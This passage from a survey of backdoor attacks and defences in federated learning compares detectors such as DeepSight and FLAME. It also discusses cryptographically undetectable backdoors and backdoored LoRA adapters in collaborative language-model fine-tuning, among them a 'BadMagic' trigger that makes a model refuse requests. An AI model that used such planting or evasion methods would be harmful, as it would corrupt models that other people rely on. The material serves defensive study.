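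These rates are all multiples of 1/40 for malicious models and 1/160 for honest ones, which is what ten rounds with four malicious and 16 honest models each would produce. The samples are therefore probably small, although catching none of 40 malicious models is clearly a failure.

Wan and colleagues tested BackdoorIndicator on CIFAR-10 with two sets of planted pictures, one from CIFAR-100 and one of traffic signs. It caught 90% to 97.5% of the models produced by model replacement and rejected no honest ones. It caught 37.5% to 47.5% of CerP's models and rejected 0.6% of the honest ones, and the attack success rate was about 72%. It caught none of 3DFed's models and rejected 17.5% of the honest ones with one set of pictures and 53.8% with the other.

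BackdoorIndicator's false positive rate on CIFAR-10 was almost zero in some of these tests, between 15% and 41% in the main tests by Li and Dai, and close to 100% in BackFed. Honest clients in BackFed may have changed the network too little to erase the planted task, but none of the three studies tested this explanation.

### Other comparisons from 2026

Bouchiha, Blanc and Han (2026), in *BackDFL*, tested DeepSight with a central server and in networks where clients exchange models directly. In the server tests, they ran the Neurotoxin attack on smartphone motion-sensor data, with 15% of the clients malicious and 25% of those clients' data poisoned. The backdoor survived DeepSight and two defences that rely on clipping, with success rates of up to 84%. Multi-Krum and FLAME reduced the rate to about 16–21%.

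FLAME did well elsewhere but much worse in BackFed, where it caught only 11.5% of malicious models with a fixed trigger on CIFAR-10 and the attack success rate was 84.2%. FLAME's ranking, like DeepSight's, therefore depends on the test.

In the tests without a server, each of 20 clients received models from ten neighbours and filtered them itself. The next table gives the highest attack success rate among the honest clients, first with DeepSight and then with the best of the 13 defences in each test. GTSRB is a set of traffic sign photos.

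| Data | Neurotoxin | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, even | 15.5%, 12.8% | 22.1%, 18.4% | 67.7%, 67.7% |
| CIFAR-10, uneven | 22.3%, 17.8% | 38.6%, 34.3% | 78.2%, 76.9% |
| GTSRB, even | 29.5%, 4.3% | 56.0%, 4.7% | 49.7%, 4.4% |
| GTSRB, uneven | 27.7%, 6.4% | 77.4%, 4.7% | 55.4%, 37.0% |

On CIFAR-10, DeepSight was close to the best defence in every test, though no defence stopped IBA. On GTSRB, DeepSight was much worse than the best defence. When the CIFAR-10 data was split evenly among clients, the least accurate honest client reached about 81% accuracy with DeepSight, lower than with any other defence. Bouchiha and colleagues think DeepSight's filtering brings too little benefit for how strict it is.

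These conditions don't suit DeepSight. It compares every local model with the same global model, but here the clients had no shared model and started from different ones. A client also saw only ten neighbours' models, which is a small number for clustering. The results are for an adapted version of DeepSight and don't include the share of malicious models it caught.

In *Your Privacy My Cloak*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSight on MNIST with evenly mixed data, 20% malicious clients and a poisoned data rate of 50%. DeepSight filtered out malicious models, but the honest clients had added random noise to their updates to protect privacy, while the attackers hadn't. The filter may have detected the missing noise instead of the backdoor.

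Several newer defences performed well in their own designers' tests. Abacha and colleagues use HDBSCAN, as DeepSight does, but apply it only to the layers in which clients' updates disagree most. A second step looks for honest clients among those flagged as suspicious. They report false positive rates below 10% in all their tests, compared with 31–32% for the nearest defence that stopped attacks about as well. The attack success rate stayed below 2.1%. They compared their method with seven other defences, but not with DeepSight.

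False alarms remain a problem for FedMAST. When Subramanian and colleagues tested it against the LGA attack with more uneven data, it rejected 83% of the updates from five honest clients and 19% of those from the other honest clients.

Newer methods can also fail on network traffic, where DeepSight did best. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026) covers defences for intrusion detection, including several versions of RepGuard, which examines the models' internal representations. In a deliberately harsh setting, RepGuard raised accuracy from 74% to 92% but did not remove the backdoor. The attack success rate was about 97%, compared with 95% for plain averaging.

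### How the number of labels and the data split could explain the results

DeepSight's flags are useful only if malicious clients' labels are more concentrated than honest clients' labels. One way to measure concentration is the chance that two random training examples from the same client have the same label.

Researchers often create uneven data by drawing each client's label shares from a Dirichlet distribution. Its parameter α controls the unevenness, and lower values make the data more uneven. With P labels, the average chance for an honest client is:

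c = (α + 1) / (Pα + 1)

If a malicious client replaces a share d of its data with examples of the attacker's label, the average chance becomes:

d² + 2d(1 − d)/P + (1 − d)² × c

The first term covers pairs of attack examples, the second covers pairs of one attack and one ordinary example, and the third covers pairs of ordinary examples. The table uses both formulas with BackFed's poisoned data rate of 20/64, or about 31%.

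| Data | Honest client | Malicious client |
|---|---|---|
| 10 labels, α = 0.5, as in BackFed's CIFAR-10 tests | 25% | 26% |
| 10 labels, α = 0.9, as in the MARS experiments | 19% | 23% |
| 10 labels, evenly mixed | 10% | 19% |
| 62 labels, evenly mixed | 2% | 11% |

In BackFed's CIFAR-10 tests, poisoning would hardly change the average label concentration of a client's data. If FEMNIST's 62 labels were evenly mixed, poisoning would make a malicious client's data about seven times as concentrated as an honest client's. FEMNIST's labels aren't equally common, but this difference between the datasets is consistent with DeepSight's much better results on FEMNIST.

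The calculation also suggests why precision on CIFAR-10 could be worse than chance. Suppose 80% of a client's pictures are dogs. If the client replaces a random 31% of its pictures with attack pictures labelled "bird", it has about 55% dogs and 31% birds, so its data is less concentrated than before. The clients with the most concentrated data would then usually be honest, and DeepSight would flag them first.

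Nobody has tested this explanation directly. FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 also differ in their pictures, network size and number of clients per round, and the changes in the output layer depend on the network's mistakes as well as on the labels. More labels don't always help. GTSRB has 43 labels, but when Bouchiha and colleagues tested the A3FL attack against DeepSight with even data, its success rate was 56% on GTSRB, compared with 22% on CIFAR-10.

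A low poisoned data rate is a less convincing explanation. Dao and colleagues blame low rates for the failure of some other defences, but 31% is well above the 10% at which DeepSight caught most of the malicious models on network traffic. Whether a given rate stands out depends on how concentrated the honest clients' data are.

### How the number of attackers could matter

The number of malicious models in each round could also affect DeepSight because it votes on whole clusters of models. In DeepSight's main tests, each round had 10 or 25 malicious models, which could form their own cluster. In BackFed's CIFAR-10 tests, about 61% of the rounds with an attack had only one. A lone malicious model has no others to cluster with, so the vote can't correct the error if DeepSight fails to flag it. If the model is clustered with honest ones, their votes may keep it from being rejected.

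Malicious models may also have been more alike in DeepSight's text test. Rieger and colleagues followed the setup of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, in which, as Dao and colleagues note, the malicious clients shared a dataset. Dao and colleagues gave each malicious client its own data. Sharing data should make the malicious models easier to group, but this explanation for DeepSight's better results is also untested.

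The number of attackers can't be the whole explanation, because every round in the MARS experiments had four malicious models and DeepSight still missed nearly all of them on CIFAR-10.

The number of attackers also affects how strong an attack is. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026) compared a single attacker with several attackers who used the same trigger. Adding attackers increased the attack success rate in every run of all 30 settings, and the average increase per setting ranged from 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points. In one setting, a single attacker who took part four times achieved a success rate within 6.1 percentage points of that achieved by four attackers.

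Lian and colleagues found that most studies of distributed backdoors report how many clients the attacker controls, but not how many of them take part in each round. Two tests in which 10% of clients are malicious can therefore expose the global model to very different amounts of poisoning.

### Errors in the code

Some disagreements may come from software mistakes, such as the miscalculated cluster distances in the DeepSight code released with 3DFed. Wan and colleagues tested DeepSight against 3DFed, but they don't say in their description of the defence where its code came from. If they reused the faulty version, their detection rates for DeepSight would be too low, including those for model replacement and CerP. It is also unclear whether others reused it.

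Errors in an attack's code can also make the attack look stronger than it is. Dao and colleagues found that the official code for A3FL allowed pixel values that a real picture can't have. When they corrected this, the attack became much less effective. They also found that most attack code adds the trigger after preprocessing the picture, although a real attacker would have to add it before. A defence that fails against such code may be failing against an attack that nobody could carry out on real pictures.

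## What inspection cannot establish

Fairer tests could settle some disagreements about detection rates, but not what a detection means. A server that rejects an update as malicious usually relies on three claims: the update is unusual, the client trained on narrow data, and the model contains a backdoor. Papers often infer one claim from another without stating the premise that connects them. In DeepSight, for instance, Rieger and colleagues argue that a model with very homogeneous training data is "very likely" poisoned.

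### From an unusual update to a backdoor

Distances and clusters support only the claim that an update differs from others in its round. Inferring that the client's data were narrow requires assuming that nothing else caused the difference, but the client might have used larger training steps, made more passes through its data or added noise to protect its privacy. Threshold exceedings are better evidence of narrow data because they depend on the client's labels, though they also depend on the network's mistakes.

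To infer a backdoor from narrow data, the server must assume that honest clients rarely have narrow data. The honest client whose photos are nearly all dogs and cats goes against this assumption. Suppose that 10 of 100 clients are malicious and nine of those have narrow data. If 18 of the 90 honest clients do too, only 9 of the 27 clients with narrow data, or a third, are malicious. If only two honest clients do, 9 of the 11 are malicious, or 82%. Whether "very likely" is right therefore depends on the honest clients' data, which the server can't see.

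The output layer also doesn't directly show which labels a client gave to which inputs. A client that labels cars as birds changes the "bird" neuron strongly, but so could an honest client with many photos of penguins, if the global model doesn't yet recognise penguins as birds.

Even a correctly identified backdoor doesn't prove that the client is dishonest, because an attacker may have tampered only with its data. The server should reject the update in either case, but banning the client would punish a victim if someone else had tampered with its data.

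### When the trigger is a natural feature

Bagdasaryan and colleagues call a backdoor "semantic" if it responds to unmodified inputs. The trigger can be a feature that occurs naturally, such as a car's colour or a striped wall behind it, or one that only the attacker has, such as a special pair of glasses. In one of their examples, a car's vision system classifies a certain advertisement as a stop sign, so the attacker doesn't have to alter any billboards.

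Even if inspection showed that a network labels cars in front of striped walls as birds, the server would still need a way to confirm that the pictures show cars. A person can see this, but a server without pictures has only the models that clients submit, and those models give conflicting labels.

The prediction an attacker plants in a text model may not be wrong. "Pasta from Astoria tastes delicious" is an ordinary sentence, and an honest user who often praises a restaurant in Astoria could train a keyboard to make the same prediction. The honest and malicious updates could be nearly identical. The sender's intention makes one of them an attack, and inspecting the weights can't reveal that intention.

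Experiments usually remove this ambiguity. For their striped-wall test, Krauß and Dmitrienko excluded pictures with the trigger from the clients' ordinary training data, so that only the attack used it. In a real system, some honest clients might have such pictures with the correct label. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) introduced attacks that avoid this problem by using "edge cases", inputs that look easy to classify but rarely appear in anyone's data. One such backdoor makes a network label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, and few honest examples contradict that false label.

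In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that, without assumptions about the training data, a planted trigger can't be distinguished from a feature that occurs naturally. They pasted hats onto photos of cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged, so every label was still correct. Adding a hat to a photo of something else then pushed the trained network towards "cat". Some triggers don't need an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a photo can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball", and adding antlers tends to make a CIFAR-10 classifier answer "deer".

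They conclude that nobody can distinguish a trigger from an ordinary feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. Some defences assume that poisoned examples produce distinctive hidden-layer outputs, others that the trigger is small. Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data, and define a feature's strength as the effect of one more example:

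strength at k examples = average output after training on k + 1 examples − average output after training on k

The method estimates a classifier's outputs on inputs that contain a given feature, and assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. This assumption is reasonable, because if another feature were stronger, it would make a more effective trigger. Estimating the outputs for one backdoor, a red square on 1% of CIFAR-10's pictures, required training 100,000 classifiers on random halves of the dataset. The method also needs the training data, which a federated server doesn't have, and it can't determine whether an attacker put the strongest feature in that data.

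### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A semantic backdoor may be hard to judge, but it can still leave traces in the weights. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether a backdoor could leave none. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly.

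A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. Separate proofs cover tests that can only run the classifier and tests that can also read its weights.

The first result applies to any classifier. A simplified version of the construction works like this:

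1. Divide the numbers in the input into n groups.
2. For each group, check whether the count of non-negative numbers is odd or even.
3. If all n results match a secret pattern, output the attacker's choice. Otherwise, output the original classifier's answer.

With 20 groups, an input has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching a randomly chosen pattern. The attacker can make any input match by changing the signs of at most 20 numbers, plus one more to select the output. However, anyone who reads the weights could find the pattern. The full version replaces the pattern with a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can create. The proof relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, known as one-way functions.

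Without the key, no efficient test can find an input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ, even if it can run both. Suppose a malicious client trains honestly and then adds a signature check. DDifs, crafted inputs and planted tasks would give the same results as for an honest model. Having the previous global model wouldn't help the server if it only compared outputs.

But a federated server can read the weights too, and Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the signature check from someone who does. The client must also return a network with the same structure as the global model, so it would have to build the check out of existing neurons. Subtracting the global model would then probably reveal large changes.

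The backdoor would also have to survive averaging, which the theorem doesn't cover. Goldwasser and colleagues do prove that an attacker can rebuild any network with one extra layer so that further gradient descent leaves it unchanged. In federated learning this would be conspicuous, because honest clients who received such a network couldn't train it.

The second result covers tests that can read all the weights and the training data. It applies only to networks with one hidden layer, whose weights are random and stay fixed while training adjusts the output layer. The attacker draws the "random" weights from a distribution with a secret direction hidden in it, and adding the key to an input activates the backdoor. There are two versions:

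- For neurons that compute a cosine, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. Much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of assumption.
- For neurons that replace negative values with zero, it assumes the hardness of sparse PCA, the problem of detecting slightly increased variation along a hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates.

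This doesn't help a malicious client, because the server chooses the random weights and an honest client returns them unchanged. If an attacker redrew them, the server would detect the change by subtracting the weights it sent from those it received. The theorem therefore fits a dishonest server better than a dishonest client.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends these results to deep networks with a fixed random first layer. Even a test with unlimited computing power could hardly distinguish the backdoored networks from networks without a backdoor. This is a different kind of backdoor, which lets the attacker find very different inputs that produce almost the same output.

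In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) add random noise to some of the weights of an ordinary trained image classifier and hide a backdoor signal in the noise. They prove that distinguishing the backdoored classifier from the same classifier with only the noise added is at least as hard as sparse PCA. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded more than 93% of the time on all three kinds of network they tested. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object that ordinary training doesn't produce such noisy classifiers. A federated server would compare the update with honest ones, so the noise itself might make the update look suspicious.

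Eggen and colleagues built a backdoor for ordinary deep networks by strengthening a direction that already separates two labels. They conjecture, but don't prove, that the backdoor is undetectable when no clean model is available. A federated server normally has a clean model unless an earlier attack has succeeded.

| Result | Networks covered | What the test can examine | Does it cover a server that holds the previous global model? |
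|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signature check | Any classifier | Outputs | For outputs, but not for weights |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random weights | One hidden layer with fixed random weights | Weights and training data | No, because the server chose the random weights |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Weights | No, because the server chose the first layer |
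| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers | Weights | No, because the comparison is with a noisy model and not an honest update |

None of these proofs shows that a client can hide a backdoor from a server that compares the client's weights with the global model's. *Attack of the Tails* addresses federated learning directly and argues that, in the general case, an efficient test is unlikely to detect whether a model has a backdoor. This claim concerns the worst case, so tests could still catch common attacks. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors planted by poisoning data, the usual method in federated learning, would probably not meet their definition of undetectable.

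They also suggest neutralising backdoors without detecting them. One way is to run the classifier on many noisy copies of each input and average the results. This works only if the noise is larger than the change that activates the backdoor, and more noise makes the classifier less accurate.

### A theory based on distance

Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, propose a theory of federated backdoors that includes both detection and removal. It describes an attack by a single number:

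δ = length of (expected average honest update − expected average malicious update)

One analysis divides defences into two types. The first rejects outliers or limits each update's influence, and works when the backdoor is planted more strongly than some threshold δ₁. The second tries to remove the backdoor after averaging by training the global model a little on clean data. It works when the backdoor's strength is below another threshold, δ₂, because removing a strongly planted backdoor would take so much retraining that the model's accuracy would suffer.

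Suppose a filter stops every attack with δ above 3, and retraining removes every backdoor with δ below 2. An attacker can then succeed by aiming for a δ of 2.5. If better retraining raised the second limit to 3 or more, the gap would close. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some pair of defences closes the gap, but they don't prove it.

The experiments used CIFAR-10 with 20 clients and tested each defence alone against an attacker that knows the defence and sees every honest update before sending its own. The table gives the smallest number of malicious clients that broke each defence.

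| Defence | Malicious clients | Attack success | Attack success with 8 malicious clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Limit on the update's length | 1 | 90.5% | 100.0% |
| Retraining on clean data | 1 | 87.5% | 98.7% |
| Krum | 1 | 97.3% | 100.0% |
| Median of group averages | 2 | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| FLAME | 2 | 55.6% | 98.3% |
| Filter that combines three distances | 4 | 98.9% | 99.3% |

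By contrast, this attacker never defeated the three best combinations of a filter with retraining. To use them, the server needs clean data, which in the main setup was about 2,000 pictures, or 4% of the training set.

DeepSight isn't among the 13 defences in the study, but its filter and clipping both belong to the first type, so the theory predicts that many malicious clients with small deviations could get past it. Rieger and colleagues expect honest updates to dilute such weak attacks. FLAME's failure supports the theory's prediction, since FLAME also combines a filter with clipping. However, its filter is different, and the attacker in this test knew far more than a real one would.

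Fenaux and colleagues also designed an attack on MARS. The attacker would match the honest models' distribution of scores, rather than only lowering its own scores, and would spread the backdoor over more neurons. They expect the attack to work but haven't tested it.

The theory's weakness is that it reduces an attack to one distance and assumes that all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution. If honest updates typically lie at a distance of 6 from their own average, a malicious update at a distance of 5 isn't an outlier. With uneven data, δ₁ could be too high for any amount of retraining to close the gap. The theory's main contribution is to show that the server doesn't have to prove that an update contains a backdoor if it can remove whatever the filter misses.

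### Language models and adapters

Label-based measures worked well on DeepSight's next-word predictor, which has one output neuron for each word. Organisations that adapt a large language model together usually train something else. With low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, they freeze the original weights W and train two small tables of numbers, A and B:

new weights = W + (α/r) × B × A

Here r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α is a fixed scaling factor. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights. With r set to 8, its adapter has 65,536 weights, and clients exchange only those.

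If the output layer is frozen, every output neuron has an update energy of zero. Calculating NEUPs would then mean dividing zero by zero, leaving no values to count as threshold exceedings. The server could still compute DDifs, because the adapter changes the model's outputs, but DDifs computed from random strings of words may reveal little about how a chatbot responds to a request.

Comparing the adapters' numbers directly can also mislead. In a layer with a single weight, B = 2 and A = 3 have the same effect as B = 6 and A = 1. A server should therefore compare the products BA instead of comparing B and A separately.

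The attacker's target is also harder to recognise, because a chatbot's backdoor can produce a whole response made of common words that may be normal in other situations. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) study a backdoor that makes the model refuse any request containing the word "BadMagic". Since chatbots also refuse some requests for good reasons, a backdoored model can look like a cautious one.

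Few studies address detecting such backdoors in collaborative training. According to Biswas and colleagues, defences that screen other participants' updates were designed for classifiers, while detectors for language models were designed for a defender who examines a model alone. Their system, CHORUS, combines the two approaches for participants who exchange adapters without a server. Each participant tests the adapters it receives in two ways.

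The first test measures how readily the adapter copies a refusal. The participant writes a prompt with three example requests and answers. The last example pairs an arbitrary word, such as "Placid", with a refusal. The participant then makes a new request containing the same word. A model with a refusal backdoor copies the example more often than a clean model does, even though "Placid" isn't the attacker's trigger. The participant flags the adapter if it refuses on more than 25% of such prompts, and all the participants who received that adapter then vote.

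The second test checks for a memorised refusal. The participant replaces the refusal in the example with a helpful answer and collects any refusals that the adapter still produces. The participant then measures how much more likely each refusal becomes when the prompt contains it. As an invented example, suppose the probability rises from 1% to 40% in the participant's own model, but only from 35% to 45% in the model with the adapter being tested. The refusal was already likely in the second model before it appeared in the prompt, which suggests that the model had memorised it. CHORUS rejects an adapter if either test flags it.

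Biswas and colleagues tested this with Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen3-8B on two unevenly divided instruction datasets. In one setup with 16 participants and one attacker, the attack had almost no visible effect for twelve rounds. It then spread until the worst-affected honest participant refused up to 78% of requests containing the trigger, compared with about 5% without an attacker.

| Measure | No defence | CHORUS |
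|---|---|---|
| Average attack success among the attacker's neighbours | 48–63% | At most 2.2% |
| Attack success for the worst-affected honest participant | Up to 78% | At most 10% |
| Malicious adapters rejected | – | 100% |
| Honest adapters rejected | – | 0.1–4.7% |

In the main setting, the first test alone missed 10% of the malicious adapters and the second alone missed 8%, but together they missed none. AlignIns, a detector that compares the directions and signs of updates, rejected more than a third of the honest adapters and missed up to a quarter of the malicious ones.

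These results show that testing behaviour can work where label counts can't. But both tests check only for refusals. A backdoor that recommends a brand or inserts a flaw into computer code would need different tests, and the participants would have to guess what kind of behaviour to test for.

Other detectors for adapters address different problems. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) train a simple classifier on 20 statistics calculated from each adapter's weights. It correctly classified every adapter in tests with three families of models. However, it learns from adapters already known to be clean or poisoned, and it is meant to screen finished adapters in public collections. In *LoRAScan*, Obidov and Guo (2026) look for sudden spikes inside the adapter while the model processes a prompt. Their method rejected 98.49%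 of malicious prompts. It could protect users of a model that already has a backdoor, but it doesn't identify the client that planted it.

An attack can also leave the server with no unusual client to find. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) cites work by Zhao and others in which the poisoned examples made up less than 10% of the training data and were spread across honest clients. The attack success rate was above 85%, and existing federated defences, which were designed to find a few malicious clients among honest ones, didn't catch it.

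### The conflict with privacy

Estimating a client's mix of labels also exposes that mix. Rieger and colleagues write that the changes in the output layer "leak" information about how often each label occurs. DeepSight uses this leak to find attackers, but whoever runs the server could use the same numbers to learn which diseases a hospital treats or which words someone types on a keyboard.

Secure aggregation prevents inspection by hiding individual updates from the server. In a simple version, pairs of clients agree on random numbers that cancel out when the server adds their updates. Suppose clients A and B have updates of 0.04 and 0.02 for some weight and agree on the number 7.3. A sends 0.04 + 7.3 = 7.34, and B sends 0.02 − 7.3 = −7.28. The server can calculate the sum, 0.06, but not either client's update. It therefore can't calculate either client's NEUPs, cluster the updates or run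 a local model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that the server also can't trace a backdoor to the client that sent it.

Rieger and colleagues argue that DeepSight offers as much privacy as plain averaging, because the published global model still mixes everyone's contributions. This is true in that a server using plain averaging also receives every update. But DeepSight needs that access, so it rules out the stronger protection of secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server. They leave a version that works with secure aggregation to future work.

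There are several possible remedies, and each has a cost:

- **Inspection in protected hardware.** CrowdGuard does this on the clients' machines, and a server could run its filter the same way. Everyone then has to trust the hardware, and the calculations take longer.
- **Inspection of encrypted updates.** In principle, cryptographic protocols can compute any of the measurements without revealing the updates. NEUPs need only a few operations per weight, but DDifs need many runs of every local model, each of which would be far slower under encryption.
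- **Inspection of small groups.** The server could see only the sum of, say, five updates. If one client's data are 60% birds and the other four clients' are 10%, the group's average is 20%, so the attack is much harder to see. Rejecting the group would also discard four honest updates.
- **Proof of a limited length.** With a zero-knowledge proof, a client can show that its update is no longer than the limit without revealing anything else about it. Fenaux and colleagues describe this as efficient, but a single malicious client out of 20 could still plant a backdoor in their test. A much lower limit would greatly reduce accuracy.
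- **Added noise.** Limiting each client's influence and adding noise to the result protects privacy and weakens backdoors. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that it only partly stopped their attack and made the model less accurate.

Retraining the global model on clean data is also compatible with secure aggregation, because the server does it after combining the updates. But it too failed against one malicious client when used alone. The three combinations that withstood every attack in *Hammer and Anvil* all include a filter that compares individual updates, which secure aggregation would hide.
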